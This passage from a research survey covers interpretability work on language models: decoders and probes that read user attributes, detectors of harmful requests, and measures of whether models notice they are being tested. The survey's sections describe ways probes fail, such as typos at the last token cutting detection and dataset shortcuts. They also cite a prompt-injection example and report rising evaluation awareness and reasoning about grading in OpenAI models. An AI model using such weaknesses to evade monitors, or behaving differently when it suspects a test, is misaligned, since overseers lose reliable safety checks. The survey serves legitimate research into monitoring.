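A researcher using a linear probe would need labelled messages for each state to find out whether a model represented the builder of the birdhouse as proud, nervous or in a hurry. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) took a more flexible approach by training one language model, the *decoder*, to answer questions in ordinary language about the activations of another, the *target*. They call this task LatentQA.

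To make a training example, a researcher gives the target a hidden instruction, such as to act like a pirate, followed by an ordinary user message. The researcher records the target's activations over the message but not over the instruction. These activations still contain some information about the instruction because the target processed it before the message. A separate language model, given the instruction, then writes a question and an answer, such as "The assistant will talk like a pirate."

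The decoder usually starts as a copy of the target. It receives a row of meaningless placeholder tokens followed by the question, and the recorded activations replace or modify those of the placeholders. Training adjusts the decoder's weights to increase

log P(answer | question, activations)

The decoder never sees the instruction or the message as text. Once trained, it can take questions that nobody included in the training data.

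Researchers can also use a decoder to steer the target. They keep the decoder's weights fixed and adjust the target's activations until the decoder is likely to give the answer they want, then let the target continue from the adjusted activations. Pan and colleagues used this method to make a model less biased, among other things. The goals in their training data are those given to the assistant, not those of its users.

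### Transluce's decoders for users

In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (2025), Choi, Huang and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce adapted the method to models' representations of their users. They trained decoders for the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1.

Choi and colleagues first needed to know what the target assumed about each user, which may differ from the truth. They inferred this from the target's answers to questions that depend on an attribute without naming it. If a user asks where to renew a driving licence and the target names an office in Tokyo, it is treating the user as a resident of Japan. They call such an assumption a *revealed belief*. GPT-4.1-mini judged which attribute each answer assumed, and could also choose "none of the above".

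| Dataset | What the target reads | Examples kept (8B, 70B) |
|---|---|---|
| SynthSys | A hidden statement about the user, then an ordinary question | 78,964 and 109,514 |
| SelfDescribe | A first-person description that hints at gender, country, occupation or religion | 2,666 and 2,585 |
| PRISM | Real conversations by people who also filled in a survey about themselves | Filtered only for gender, with the 8B model |

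The training data came from SynthSys and covers 80 attributes. In one example, the hidden statement is that the user exercises a few times a month, and the user asks how many calories to eat per day. The researchers kept an example only if the target's answers reflected the attribute, and did so more than its answers to the same question without the statement. The second condition is needed because a model may assume by default that everybody lives in the United States, so its answers could reflect that attribute even without the statement.

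The decoder received only the activations over the user's question. A question about calories doesn't reveal how often somebody exercises, so the decoder had to use information the target had carried over from the hidden statement. This is a good safeguard against guessing from the question's wording, but it doesn't show that the target inferred anything, because the answer was in the statement.

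For some decoders, the researchers held six attributes back from training, including gender, age group and marital status. On these attributes, the decoders mostly did as well as or better than asking the target a direct, open question, except on the SelfDescribe examples about country, occupation and religion. Asking the target direct multiple-choice questions often worked well too.

Direct questions did worst on users' gender in the real conversations. The 8B decoder named the user's actual gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% for asking the model. The 70B decoder was right 47% of the time, compared with 26% for an open question and 6% for multiple choice. Choi and colleagues suggest that asking may become less reliable as models become more capable. But 6% is so far below chance that it probably reflects an unwillingness to name a gender more than ignorance of it. The 70B decoder's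 47% is also poor, since always giving the same answer would score about half if men and women were equally common.

The 8B decoder agreed with the target's revealed belief in 73% of conversations, more often than it agreed with the facts. If both agreement rates cover the same conversations, then in at least 12% of them the decoder matched the target's mistake rather than the user's actual gender, as a decoder that reads the target should. It also predicted revealed beliefs better than a linear probe trained on users' actual genders, the usual way to train such probes. However, the probe had learned to predict actual gender, which is slightly different from the revealed belief that the test scored. The probe also received activations from only the last five tokens, while the decoder received activations from the user's whole last message.

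The revealed beliefs in these real conversations are also less independent of self-report than they sound. The researchers obtained them by having the target write a realistic biography box and an obituary for the user. For SelfDescribe, they began the entry, up to "gender =" or "country =", and let the target complete it. Filling in a blank for the user's gender amounts to answering an explicit question about it. The driving licence and the calories are much better examples of behaviour that depends on the attribute.

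### Editing the target's picture

Choi and colleagues then tested whether the decoder's answers reflect information the target uses. They adjusted the activations in 20 small steps to change the decoder's answer, for example from Switzerland to Lebanon, and checked whether the target then treated the user differently. It usually did when the decoder read all the target's layers. When the decoder read only a middle layer, its answer changed but the target's output changed much less, even though the two kinds of decoder had been about equally good at reading user attributes. So a decoder can describe users accurately from information that has little influence on the target's output.

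For the other edits, which didn't involve the decoder, the researchers looked for individual units in the network, called neurons, that strongly influenced which country the target assigned to the user. They found 14 for France, 26 for India and 8 for South Korea. In one test, the user writes that they can't start the day without kimchi stew. As the researchers raised the activity of the France neurons, the target became more likely to enter France as the user's country, and the decoder's answer changed accordingly. The decoder had never trained on edits of this kind, and the single-layer version tracked them as well as the other version did.

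This is the strongest evidence in the study, because the user's message stayed the same. A decoder that only guessed from the words "kimchi stew" would have kept answering South Korea. The result still does not answer Viegas's question, since strong activity in these neurons might resemble a message that mentions France as much as a belief that the user is French. The study again measured behaviour by an entry in a biography box. The evidence would be more convincing if the target began to quote prices in euros.

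### Three later kinds of decoder

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained decoders on a wider mix of tasks. One part of the training uses Pan's questions about hidden instructions. Another turns seven classification tasks into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a text is positive. In a third, the decoder receives an activation and predicts the text before or after it. This task needs no labels, so the researchers can use as much text as they like.

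Researchers tested the oracles on models that had learned secrets. One target had learned to play Taboo, in which it gives hints about a word such as "tree" but never says it. The oracle received the question "What is the secret word?" along with activations from just before the target's reply. According to Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the work, the oracles matched or beat the best earlier method on three of four such tasks, although they had been trained only on the original model, before it learned the secret.

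The Taboo result is impressive partly because the target model learned the word in training, so a decoder can't find it by copying the conversation. But the evidence for a user's goal is in the conversation, so a decoder that recovers the text can infer the goal from it. Success at extracting a model's secrets is therefore only weak evidence that the same decoder can read the model's picture of its user.

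*Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) added an intermediate step that people can inspect. One part of the system translates the target's activations into a short list of concepts, and another answers questions using that list. After further training on Transluce's data about users, the system could accurately recover users' attributes. The researchers also used it to find jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training), secret hints and concepts that they had implanted.

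The list reveals some of the second part's guesses. Suppose the second part answers that the user is Korean. If the list contains only "fermented food" and "breakfast", the second part probably inferred that itself. If the list includes "Korean speaker", the conclusion more likely came from the target, although the part that wrote the list may have added it.

*Natural language autoencoders* do without questions and labelled answers. In this method, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed at Anthropic, one model describes an activation in a few short paragraphs. A second model receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the pair for a close match, which the researchers measure as

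FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activation)/(average squared error of always giving the mean activation)

FVE (fraction of variance explained) compares the error of the rebuilt activations with the error from always giving the mean. If those errors are 0.15 and 0.50, the FVE is 0.70. The trained systems reached 0.6 to 0.8. The reward doesn't require the description to be true or even readable. To get readable text, the researchers first trained the describing model on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written of the text up to each activation. Its descriptions of a model's internal state therefore developed from summaries of text.

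The descriptions included user traits that the context implied, such as gender and occupation. The most detailed case concerns an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one conversation, the descriptions repeatedly included the idea that the user's first language was really Russian. This idea appeared before the user mentioned vodka, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five conversations, each ending in a different language, the descriptions named the right language well before the model switched to it and hardly ever named other foreign languages.

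The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language, and they found such examples in the training data. This check is valuable because it doesn't depend on the decoder's output. It confirms why the model switched languages, but it is weaker evidence that the model had a belief about the user. The activations may have contained only a growing tendency to reply in Russian, and the decoder may have added a plausible reason for it. Similarly, Kwon's probe may have detected the coming reply rather than the sender's wish.

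Editing the description could help here. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues can change a word in a description, rebuild the activation from both versions and steer the target model along the difference. When they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made matching edits throughout the description of a half-finished poem, the model changed its rhyme about half the time. In another test, a hidden instruction told the model that even numbers earn a reward, and the user asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made the model give odd numbers more often. Nobody appears to have made the corresponding edit in the Russian case, which would change the user from a native Russian speaker to a native English speaker but still say that the reply will be in Russian. If the reply then came in English, the belief about the user would be a much better explanation.

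### Whose inference is it?

The target model never receives the question put to the decoder, so the decoder's answer isn't a self-report by the target. This avoids the problem that Martorell and Bianchi found, in which a question about a state displaced the state itself. But the answer comes from a second language model, which knows a great deal about people and may make its own guess. Anthropic gives the example of a target that has noticed several things about a user without concluding that the user is Irish. A decoder trained to predict where users come from might put the clues together itself and answer "Irish". The same objection applies to probes, but it is more serious for decoders, because a decoder can infer far more from a few clues than a weighted sum can.

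Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested how much the decoders need the activations. They used questions from earlier studies, such as what the currency of a named country is. A LatentQA decoder for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 64%, and the same Llama model also averaged 64% when it read only the text and the question. With another model, Ministral, the decoder scored 61%, while reading the text gave 68%.

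The researchers also trained a model to reconstruct the text from the activations of a single layer, then had an ordinary Llama answer from the reconstruction. Llama averaged 64% over the six kinds of question, compared with 61% for a decoder that read the same layer. A decoder can therefore succeed by recovering the text from the activations and answering as any reader would, which researchers call *text inversion*.

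The next test gave the target knowledge that the decoder lacked. Li and colleagues trained the target on biographies of fictional people, then asked the decoder about those people. In the first version, each person's attributes fit the stereotypes associated with their name. The researchers shuffled the attributes in the second version and invented both names and attributes in the third.

| What the target had learned | Country | Food | Drink | Music | Sport | Board game |
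|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypical attributes | 72% | 19% | 1% | 33% | 29% | 42% |
| Shuffled attributes | 3% | 3% | 0% | 6% | 8% | 1% |
| Invented names and attributes | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The decoder did well only where a stereotype would have given the right answer. On the shuffled version, its answers fit the original stereotypes better than what the target had learned. When the researchers instead trained only the decoder on the facts, its answers about people the target had never been trained on were "correct" 12% to 45% of the time. Some of those answers may have been lucky guesses, since each attribute had at most ten possible values.

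The decoder may not be the only cause of the failures. In a related test, a linear probe trained on the target's activations found the right attribute only 18% to 38% of the time, so the activations may not have held these facts in an easily readable form. The study also concerns facts about third parties, not users. But it shows that a decoder answers from stereotypes when the activations contain little usable information.

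This affects how to interpret Transluce's 73%. The decoder began as a copy of the target, so if it recovers the conversation from the activations and guesses from that, its guesses will tend to match the target's, including the wrong ones. Agreement with the target's mistakes is therefore weaker evidence than it would be from an unrelated decoder. The study compared the decoder with linear probes and with direct questions to the target. A closer comparison would be another copy of the target, given the same training on questions about users but shown the text of the conversation instead of the activations. The decoder's advantage over that copy would measure what the activations add beyond the text.

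In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to make text inversion less useful during training. They had another model split a target model's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the words of the first part, but plausibly answerable from its activations. On a set of tests where guessing scores 0, replacing Pan's questions with these raised an oracle's score from 0.244 to 0.310, and further changes raised it to 0.435. The answers also became less vague. Bauer and colleagues report that the oracles' answers still often contain made-up details, and that extra training on narrow tasks never beat simple linear probes.

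Asking the same question several times and keeping only answers that recur can reduce invention. On the Taboo task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When Bauer's group took ten answers and required at least eight to agree, they kept 19.4% of the cases, and 94.3% of those were right. Out of 1,000 cases, this gives 183 right answers and 11 wrong ones, instead of 466 and 534. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues similarly found that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens, and that claims about the general theme are more reliable than specific details.

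Agreement filters out random inventions but not a guess that the decoder makes consistently. A decoder that has recovered "kimchi stew" will answer "Korean" every time, whatever the target has inferred. Fraser-Taliente's group could also verify only claims about the text itself, and a description that gets the text right may still be wrong about what the model has inferred from it.

A decoder's probabilities can also contain information that its answers don't show. In a test of whether a model was flattering its user, an oracle based on Qwen answered "No" so often that its accuracy was 50%, but the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No" distinguished flattery from other responses with an AUC of 0.83.

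The most useful inputs for checking a decoder are those that the decoder and the target respond to differently. Li and colleagues propose collecting such inputs and testing whether the decoder changes its answer when it receives the target's activations. For users, this would mean finding messages that the decoder, given only the text, interprets differently from the target. If the decoder gives the target's interpretation once it receives the activations, it can't have arrived at it by recovering the text.

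### From who the user is to what the user wants

Almost all these results concern traits, such as gender or nationality. The Russian case comes closest to a wish, because the model seems to have predicted which language the user would like to read. But the inference was about the user's background, and it led the model away from English, which someone who writes in English would more likely want to read.

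A user's traits can help a model serve the user's goal without revealing that goal. A model that represents a user as French can give an exchange rate in euros, but it may not represent whether the user is planning a holiday or paying an invoice. Traits also suit this method better than goals do, because a trait like nationality stays the same throughout a conversation and takes one of a list of values, while goals often change and don't fit a fixed list.

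A researcher could adapt Transluce's procedure to users' wishes. The researcher would give the target model a hidden statement that the user has just finished something and wants it admired, along with a user message that only presents the birdhouse. The researcher would train the decoder on activations over that message, then test it on messages with no hidden statement, where the target has to infer the wish.

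The filtering would need to change, though. Choi and colleagues keep an example only if the target's answers reflect the attribute, and they treat those answers as evidence of what the target believes. Several of Kwon's models gave feedback to proud senders even though a probe could detect the senders' wish for recognition. This rule would either drop those examples or label them "wants criticism", and a decoder that correctly found "wants recognition" in the activations would be marked wrong. A test for wishes should keep these cases and score the decoder twice, once against what the sender wanted and once against what the target did. It should also include the copy that reads only the text, because that copy would probably identify the wish too on messages as plain as Kwon's.

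## Probes for harmful purposes

Few studies have used probes to look for a wish for praise or sympathy, but many have used them to look for harmful purposes, mostly for practical reasons. A company that runs a chatbot wants to stop dangerous requests before the model answers them, and a probe can check each request using activations that the model computes anyway. Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) report in *Safety Beyond the Interface* that their probe ran in under a millisecond, while the model typically took 50 to 500 milliseconds to generate text. Labeled data is also easy to get. Kwon had to write every message about a birdhouse, whereas researchers who study harmful requests can download dozens of labeled public datasets, although most of the labels don't record what anybody intended.

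### Three labels called "harmful intent"

A nurse and a poisoner might ask a chatbot, in exactly the same words, what dose of a heart drug would kill an adult. The nurse wants to prevent an overdose and the poisoner wants to cause one. Researchers use "harmful intent" for at least three different labels, none of which distinguishes these two people.

One label records whether the request is harmful, which often depends on its topic. In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026) describe their subject as adversarial intent, but train and test on prompts labeled for harmfulness. An annotator who considers lethal doses a dangerous topic would label both questions harmful.

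Another label records where the request came from. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, combined 18 datasets containing about 105,000 prompts. Some of the datasets contain only attacks and others only harmless text, so the source alone determines the label of each prompt in them.

A third label records whether the model gives a harmful reply to the input. In *Learning to Stay Safe*, Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026) trained a linear probe to predict this before the model began its reply, and they describe what the probe detects as harmful intent. Its AUC was above 0.9 on every family of models they tested. The label depends on the model as well as the message, since one model may answer a request that another refuses.

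| What the label records | Nurse's question | Poisoner's question |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the topic is dangerous | Harmful | Harmful |
| Whether the request comes from an attack dataset | Harmful if somebody put this sentence in one | Same as the nurse's |
| Whether the model gives a harmful reply | Harmful if the model states the dose | Same as the nurse's |
| What the person is trying to do | Harmless | Harmful |

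Identical text produces identical activations, so no probe could fill in the last row from these questions unless something else in the conversation differed, for example because the nurse had earlier mentioned a patient's chart.

Labels based on the source can also attribute a purpose to the wrong person. Fomin's malicious data include *indirect prompt injections*, which are instructions that an attacker hides in material the assistant processes for somebody else. In one example, the user only wants the details of a laptop, but the shop's product description contains a request to email the user's search history to a stranger. Another dataset comes from a research challenge to attack an email system, where most participants presumably wanted to do well in the challenge rather than hurt anyone.

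### Familiar data and new sources

Khatri and colleagues tested their probe on three benchmarks. They trained it on activations from the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B and reported its F1, which is

F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

where P is the share of flagged prompts that really are harmful and R is the share of harmful prompts that the probe flags. It scored 99.1% on WildJailbreak, 82.7% on BeaverTails and 83.5% on AEGIS 2.0. On WildJailbreak they used only the plainly worded requests, which may be easier. BeaverTails labels the answer to each question as safe or unsafe, and a probe that reads only the question can't know which answer goes with it. That may explain part of the lower score.

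These are good results for a small classifier, and close to those of some separate safety models with billions of parameters. But the probe was a six-layer network with 12.6 million parameters, so the results don't establish the paper's conclusion that the harmful and harmless prompts are "linearly separable". The paper also gives no surface baseline, and each probe's training and test prompts came from the same dataset.

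Fomin measured how much a probe's score depends on how the test prompts are chosen. With ordinary cross-validation, which splits all the prompts at random, a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 0.996. Fomin then held out one dataset at a time, training the probe on the others and testing it on the one held out, and the AUC fell to 0.912. For probes on three other models, which had all scored above 0.99 with random splits, the AUC fell by between 0.080 and 0.165.

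The probes did much worse on some datasets than on average. When InjecAgent was held out of training, the probe on Llama caught 98.9% of its attacks, while a probe on the small Qwen-3.5-2B caught none. The Llama probe caught only 42.8% of the harmful requests in HarmBench and flagged 17.4% of ordinary Enron emails.

One possible explanation is that the probes recognise datasets. A separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset from the same activations 89.1% of the time, and recognising a dataset that contains only attacks is enough to label its prompts correctly. But this can't be the full explanation, because accuracy also fell by 12.5 points on datasets that contain both kinds of prompt. Fomin identified 14 features that looked like such shortcuts, and removing them changed the AUC by only 0.1 points. Removing the 16 directions that best identified the dataset made the probe slightly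 worse on new sources. Information about harm and information about the source seem to overlap in the activations, which would make it hard to remove one without damaging the other.

*Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) repeated the comparison with 29 datasets and 168,440 prompts, about a third of them malicious. The linear probe again read the last token of the user's message in Llama-3.1-8B. Its AUC was 0.998 with random splits but averaged 0.81 when the researchers held out whole datasets. Four other probes that read more of the message averaged up to 0.92 on the held-out datasets. These averages cover only the seven datasets that contain both malicious and harmless prompts. Across all 29, the five probes classified 77.5% to 82.1% of prompts correctly.

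The table shows how often the linear probe was right on some of the datasets when it had not trained on them.

| Held-out dataset | Contents | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | Attacks hidden in the output of software tools | 100% |
| AdvBench | Harmful requests | 96.0% |
| HarmBench | Harmful requests | 43.0% |
| Alpaca | Ordinary instructions | 99.5% |
| Enron | Ordinary emails | 74.5% |
| xLAM | Harmless use of software tools | 7.3% |
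| APIGen-MT | Harmless conversations that use tools | 0.4% |

The probe caught every attack in InjecAgent, but it also flagged nearly all the harmless text that involved tools. It may have learned to associate that format with attacks. That wouldn't explain its results on AgentDojo, which consists almost entirely of attacks on assistants that use tools, because the probe missed most of them. David and colleagues conclude that the probes learn a mixture of intent and the surface features of particular datasets. Their study agrees with Fomin's, but the two share an author and many datasets, so they aren't fully independent.

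### Instruction patterns and trigger words

In an earlier paper, *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which surface features such probes learn. They trained each probe on one malicious and one harmless dataset. The probes were at least 98% accurate on new prompts from the same two sources but did very badly on harmful requests from other sources. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B detected 41.7% of the requests in AdvBench and 29.0% of those in HarmBench, and one on the larger Gemma-3-27B detected none of those in HarmBench.

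A baseline that counted words and short phrases did almost as well as the probes on familiar data, usually with more than 95% accuracy, so vocabulary alone could explain most of the probes' success.

Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of malicious prompts while keeping their grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes correctly labelled only 8% to 37% of these cleaned prompts as harmless. When GPT-4o reworded the cleaned prompts from two of the datasets, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The researchers conclude that the probes had learned the typical phrasing of malicious instructions. The probes had also learned trigger words, since they flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions such as how to kill (stop) a Python process.

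The reworded prompts were all harmless, so a probe that called every one of them harmless would have scored 100% on the rewording test. Rewording the original harmful requests as well would show whether the probes could still detect them.

The design also made shortcuts hard to avoid. If every malicious example comes from one collection and every harmless example from another, a probe can separate them by style without detecting harm. Its failure on other sources shows that the training data were inadequate, but not that the model's activations lack information about harm. Wang and colleagues make a similar distinction. When they asked three of the models directly whether prompts were safe, the models were right at least 96.5% of the time, which was better than the probes did on unfamiliar sources. But this test used the original prompts, so the models could have relied on some of the same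 trigger words. Asking them about prompts like the bread example would have been more informative.

More varied training data helps. Fomin trained a probe on the same Llama model using all the datasets except the one being tested. The probe caught 90.8% of the requests in AdvBench but fewer than half of those in HarmBench.

Mohammad and Bayazıt trained their method on a single dataset, WildGuardMix, which contains both harmful and safe prompts, and tested it on other benchmarks without retraining. At every layer, the method measures how far the activation points in a direction associated with harm, and it classifies the prompt by how this measure changes from layer to layer. On XSTest, the source of the harmless questions with alarming words, it had an F1 of 91% to 96%, depending on the model, so probes evidently don't have to depend on trigger words as much as Wang's did. It transferred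 less well to ToxicChat, where it scored only 63% to 75%. Its scores of 97% to 99% on HarmBench are less impressive because that dataset contains only harmful requests, so a method that flagged every prompt would score 100%.

### What ordinary typos do to a probe

Changing the source alters many things at once. David and colleagues also made a much smaller change by adding the kind of mistakes people make when typing in a hurry. They trained the linear probe on clean text and tested it on messages with an average of 3.3 edited characters. Depending on the message, they hit a neighbouring key in the last word and in an earlier one, typed a capital too soon, replaced a final question mark with a full stop, or added or removed a final full stop.

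The probe's AUC fell only slightly, from 0.998 to 0.993. But with the cutoff set so that 1% of harmless messages caused false alarms, the share of malicious messages it caught fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it caught 96.7%. Most messages' scores barely changed, but a minority of malicious messages scored much lower.

The models usually still understood the messages. The researchers had three models reply to 100 prompts with and without these typos, then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 compare the replies. It judged that the models had interpreted the request the same way in at least 96% of cases for each model and each type of prompt.

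The probe failed because it read the activations at the last token. A typo in a word changed the direction of the activation at that token by an average of 43 to 56 degrees, while the activations at the ends of two unrelated prompts differed by about 35 degrees. About ten tokens later, the disturbance had shrunk to less than 15% of its original size. A typo early in a long message therefore has little effect on a probe that reads the last token, but a typo in the last word or a changed punctuation mark at the end falls where the probe reads. The edits may also have changed how the model splits words into tokens, and the study doesn't measure how much of the probe's loss came from that.

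Further tests support this explanation. A more complex classifier reading the same token lost 12.5 points, slightly more than the linear probe's 12.0. A linear probe that read the average activation over the last 16 tokens lost only 0.9 points, and probes that read the whole message lost at most 0.5. Training the original probe on messages with typos brought detection back to 93.8%. When the researchers added a short fixed text after each message and trained the probe to read the end of that text, it caught 99.3% of malicious messages without typos and 98.7% with them.

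So the typos show that a probe's reading from one token can change a great deal while Llama's interpretation of the message stays the same. Kwon's probe for the birdhouse messages also reads a single token, but that token comes at the end of a line with fixed wording, which probably protects the reading from typos in the opening.

Typos reduce the linear probe's detection rate much less than testing it on a dataset it wasn't trained on. On the seven mixed datasets, the probe caught an average of only 38.9% of malicious messages when the test dataset was left out of its training, again at a 1% false alarm rate. Adding typos reduced this to 35.4%.

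### Harmful, or about to be refused?

Chatbots usually refuse harmful requests, so a probe that seems to detect harm may be detecting that the model is about to refuse, just as Kwon's probe might have detected the reply the model was about to give. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated harmfulness from refusal in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* by studying cases where a model refused a harmless request or accepted a harmful one.

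They used three models, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B, and read the activations in two places. One was the last token of the user's request. The other was the last of the formatting tokens that follow the request and come just before the reply. At each place, they computed the average activation for harmful requests that the model refused and for harmless requests that it accepted. They then scored the mismatched cases by

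s = cos(h, average of refused harmful) − cos(h, average of accepted harmless)

where cos is the cosine between two activations, and a positive score means that h is closer to the refused harmful requests.

At the end of the request, the activations grouped requests by whether they were harmful. Harmful requests that the model went on to accept mostly had positive scores, and harmless ones it went on to refuse had negative scores. Just before the reply, the pattern reversed, and the activations grouped requests by whether the model was about to refuse. A probe that reads the later position may therefore be predicting whether the model will refuse. Fomin and David's group read the end of the user's message, where this is less of a concern.

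Zhao and colleagues also steered the models. Adding the harmfulness direction made Llama-3 refuse up to 94% of harmless requests, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse up to 100%. This alone doesn't show that the directions do different things, so the researchers added a question to each request asking whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. For a harmless request, the right answer is "No", which is also the word a model might use to refuse. Steering towards refusal generally left the answer at "No", while steering towards harmfulness tended to change it to "Certainly". These opposite effects are much stronger evidence that the directions do different things than a low cosine between them.

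The harmfulness reading is far from perfect, though. Used as a classifier, the average score across layers correctly labelled 79% to 100% of the harmless requests that the models had refused. It identified 94% of the harmful requests that Llama-2 had accepted, but only 59% for Llama-3 and 55% for Qwen2. The newer models may have accepted the harmful requests it missed because they hadn't represented them as harmful, or they may have done so without the method detecting it.

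The study also doesn't separate a harmful request from a harmful purpose. The nurse's question could cause harm if the wrong person read the answer, so "Certainly" would be a reasonable reply to it. The harmfulness directions also varied more across risk categories than the refusal directions did, as one would expect if they partly record the topic.

A test for purpose would vary the purpose and the topic independently. For example, a nurse discussing a patient's chart might ask about a lethal dose, and someone who has just announced a plan to poison a neighbour might ask when the pharmacy closes. A probe for dangerous topics would flag the nurse, while a probe for harmful purposes should flag the other person. The researcher would need many such pairs from different writers. As with the sister who wants blunt feedback, the researcher would also need conversations in which the plan belongs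 to somebody else, such as a character in a story.

### When malicious requests are rare

The datasets used to train these probes contain far more malicious requests than an ordinary chatbot is likely to receive. This affects how often an alarm is right. Let π be the share of requests that are malicious, t the share of those that the probe catches, and f the share of harmless requests that it flags by mistake. Then

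share of alarms that are right = πt/(πt + (1 − π)f)

Suppose 1 request in 1,000 is malicious, and a probe flags 99% of malicious requests and 1% of harmless ones. Among 100,000 requests, it flags 99 malicious ones and 999 harmless ones, so only about 9% of the requests it flags are malicious.

The same probe would have an F1 of 99% if half the requests in a test were malicious, but only about 17% if 1 in 1,000 were. For half its alarms to be correct at that lower rate, it could flag only about 0.1% of harmless requests.

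A probe that is right in only 9% of its alarms can still be useful if each alarm just triggers a slower, more careful check, because just over 1% of requests would need that check. But an alarm would be a poor reason to refuse a request outright or accuse somebody of planning a crime. If the detection rate were 38.9%, as David and colleagues found on unfamiliar sources, and the false alarm rate were still 1%, fewer than 4% of alarms would be right.

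## Probes for whether the model thinks it is being tested

A user may send a message because they want the task done or because they want to see how the model behaves. The harmful requests in HarmBench, for example, are there to test whether a model will refuse. Telling a test from real use therefore means recognizing something about the user's purpose. Researchers call this ability *evaluation awareness*. It matters because developers rely on tests to decide whether a model is safe to release, and the results will mislead them if the model behaves better when it suspects a test.

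Researchers have unusually reliable ground truth for these probes because they know whether each transcript came from a benchmark or a real user. But a transcript's source shows only what the person was doing, not what the model thought they were doing. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* that real users sometimes test chatbots too, and that a model may mistake a benchmark question for an ordinary request.

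*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between recognising a test, mentioning it and acting on it. Researchers have three ways to measure recognition. They can ask the model, count how often it mentions testing in its written reasoning, or probe and steer its activations. The mentions in its reasoning are unprompted, but they are still self-reports, like its answers to direct questions. Probing and steering don't require the model to put its suspicion into words.

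### Asking the model

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough study of direct questions. It gave 12 models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked up to five questions about each, such as whether the conversation was an evaluation. A transcript's score is the share of answers that call it a test. The AUC for distinguishing tests from real use ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. For each of three commercial developers, the newest model did better than the older ones. *EvalDetectBench* also describes an earlier study by Needham and colleagues, which reported a best AUC of 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work.

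Whether a model calls a transcript a test depends heavily on the question it is asked. On two benchmarks of practical work, GPT-5.4 classified at most 5% of transcripts as tests when asked about the motivation for the interaction, but more than 89% when asked about its origin. Both answers make some sense, because one goal can serve another. Someone who builds a programming benchmark wants the model to fix the program in order to find out whether it can.

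The models' scores also depended on which model had written the assistant's side of the conversation. All six models in one experiment scored real conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as less test-like than real conversations with other models. The assistant's identity accounted for 11% of the variation in scores, although it gives no information about the user's purpose. The effect remained when another model rewrote up to nine of the last messages.

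Asking a model whether something is a test may make it suspect one. This doesn't affect AUC if the question raises every score equally, but it can if the question raises the scores of ambiguous conversations most. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound, because a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. That assumes the model answers honestly, which they did not test.

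### Counting mentions

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, published a count of how often a model mentioned being evaluated during an experimental training run. The rate rose from 2% of cases early in the run to 20.6% later on, according to *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025). According to a description quoted in a discussion of *a toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, the run was part of the training of OpenAI's model o3 and came before any safety training. The model therefore didn't learn to suspect tests from safety training.

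The rise could mean that the model recognised tests more often, or that it recognised them as often as before but wrote this down more often, perhaps because it had learned to reason at greater length. The count can't distinguish between these explanations, and it provides no information about the 79.4% of cases in which the later model mentioned no test. It also depends on the model having somewhere to write its suspicions. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues cite a finding that models without written reasoning mention tests less than 1% of the time, though these models don't obviously behave as if they were unaware of being tested.

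Counts can also include thoughts that aren't about the user. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, published by OpenAI, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) followed up the result in o3 and newer models. They report that reasoning about how a task is graded or overseen increased during capabilities training, across safety tests, capability tests and games. A model that reasons about how its answer will be scored may be doing so out of a habit formed in training, without having concluded anything about the user.

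A newer model can mention testing less often than its predecessor but identify tests more often when asked. Donnelly and colleagues cite figures from the UK AI Security Institute, which questioned two versions of Claude after each interaction. Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time, and its successor, Opus 4.6, did so 45.5% of the time. The share of interactions in which the model mentioned testing unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Someone who counted only unprompted mentions would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of tests.

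### Probing the activations

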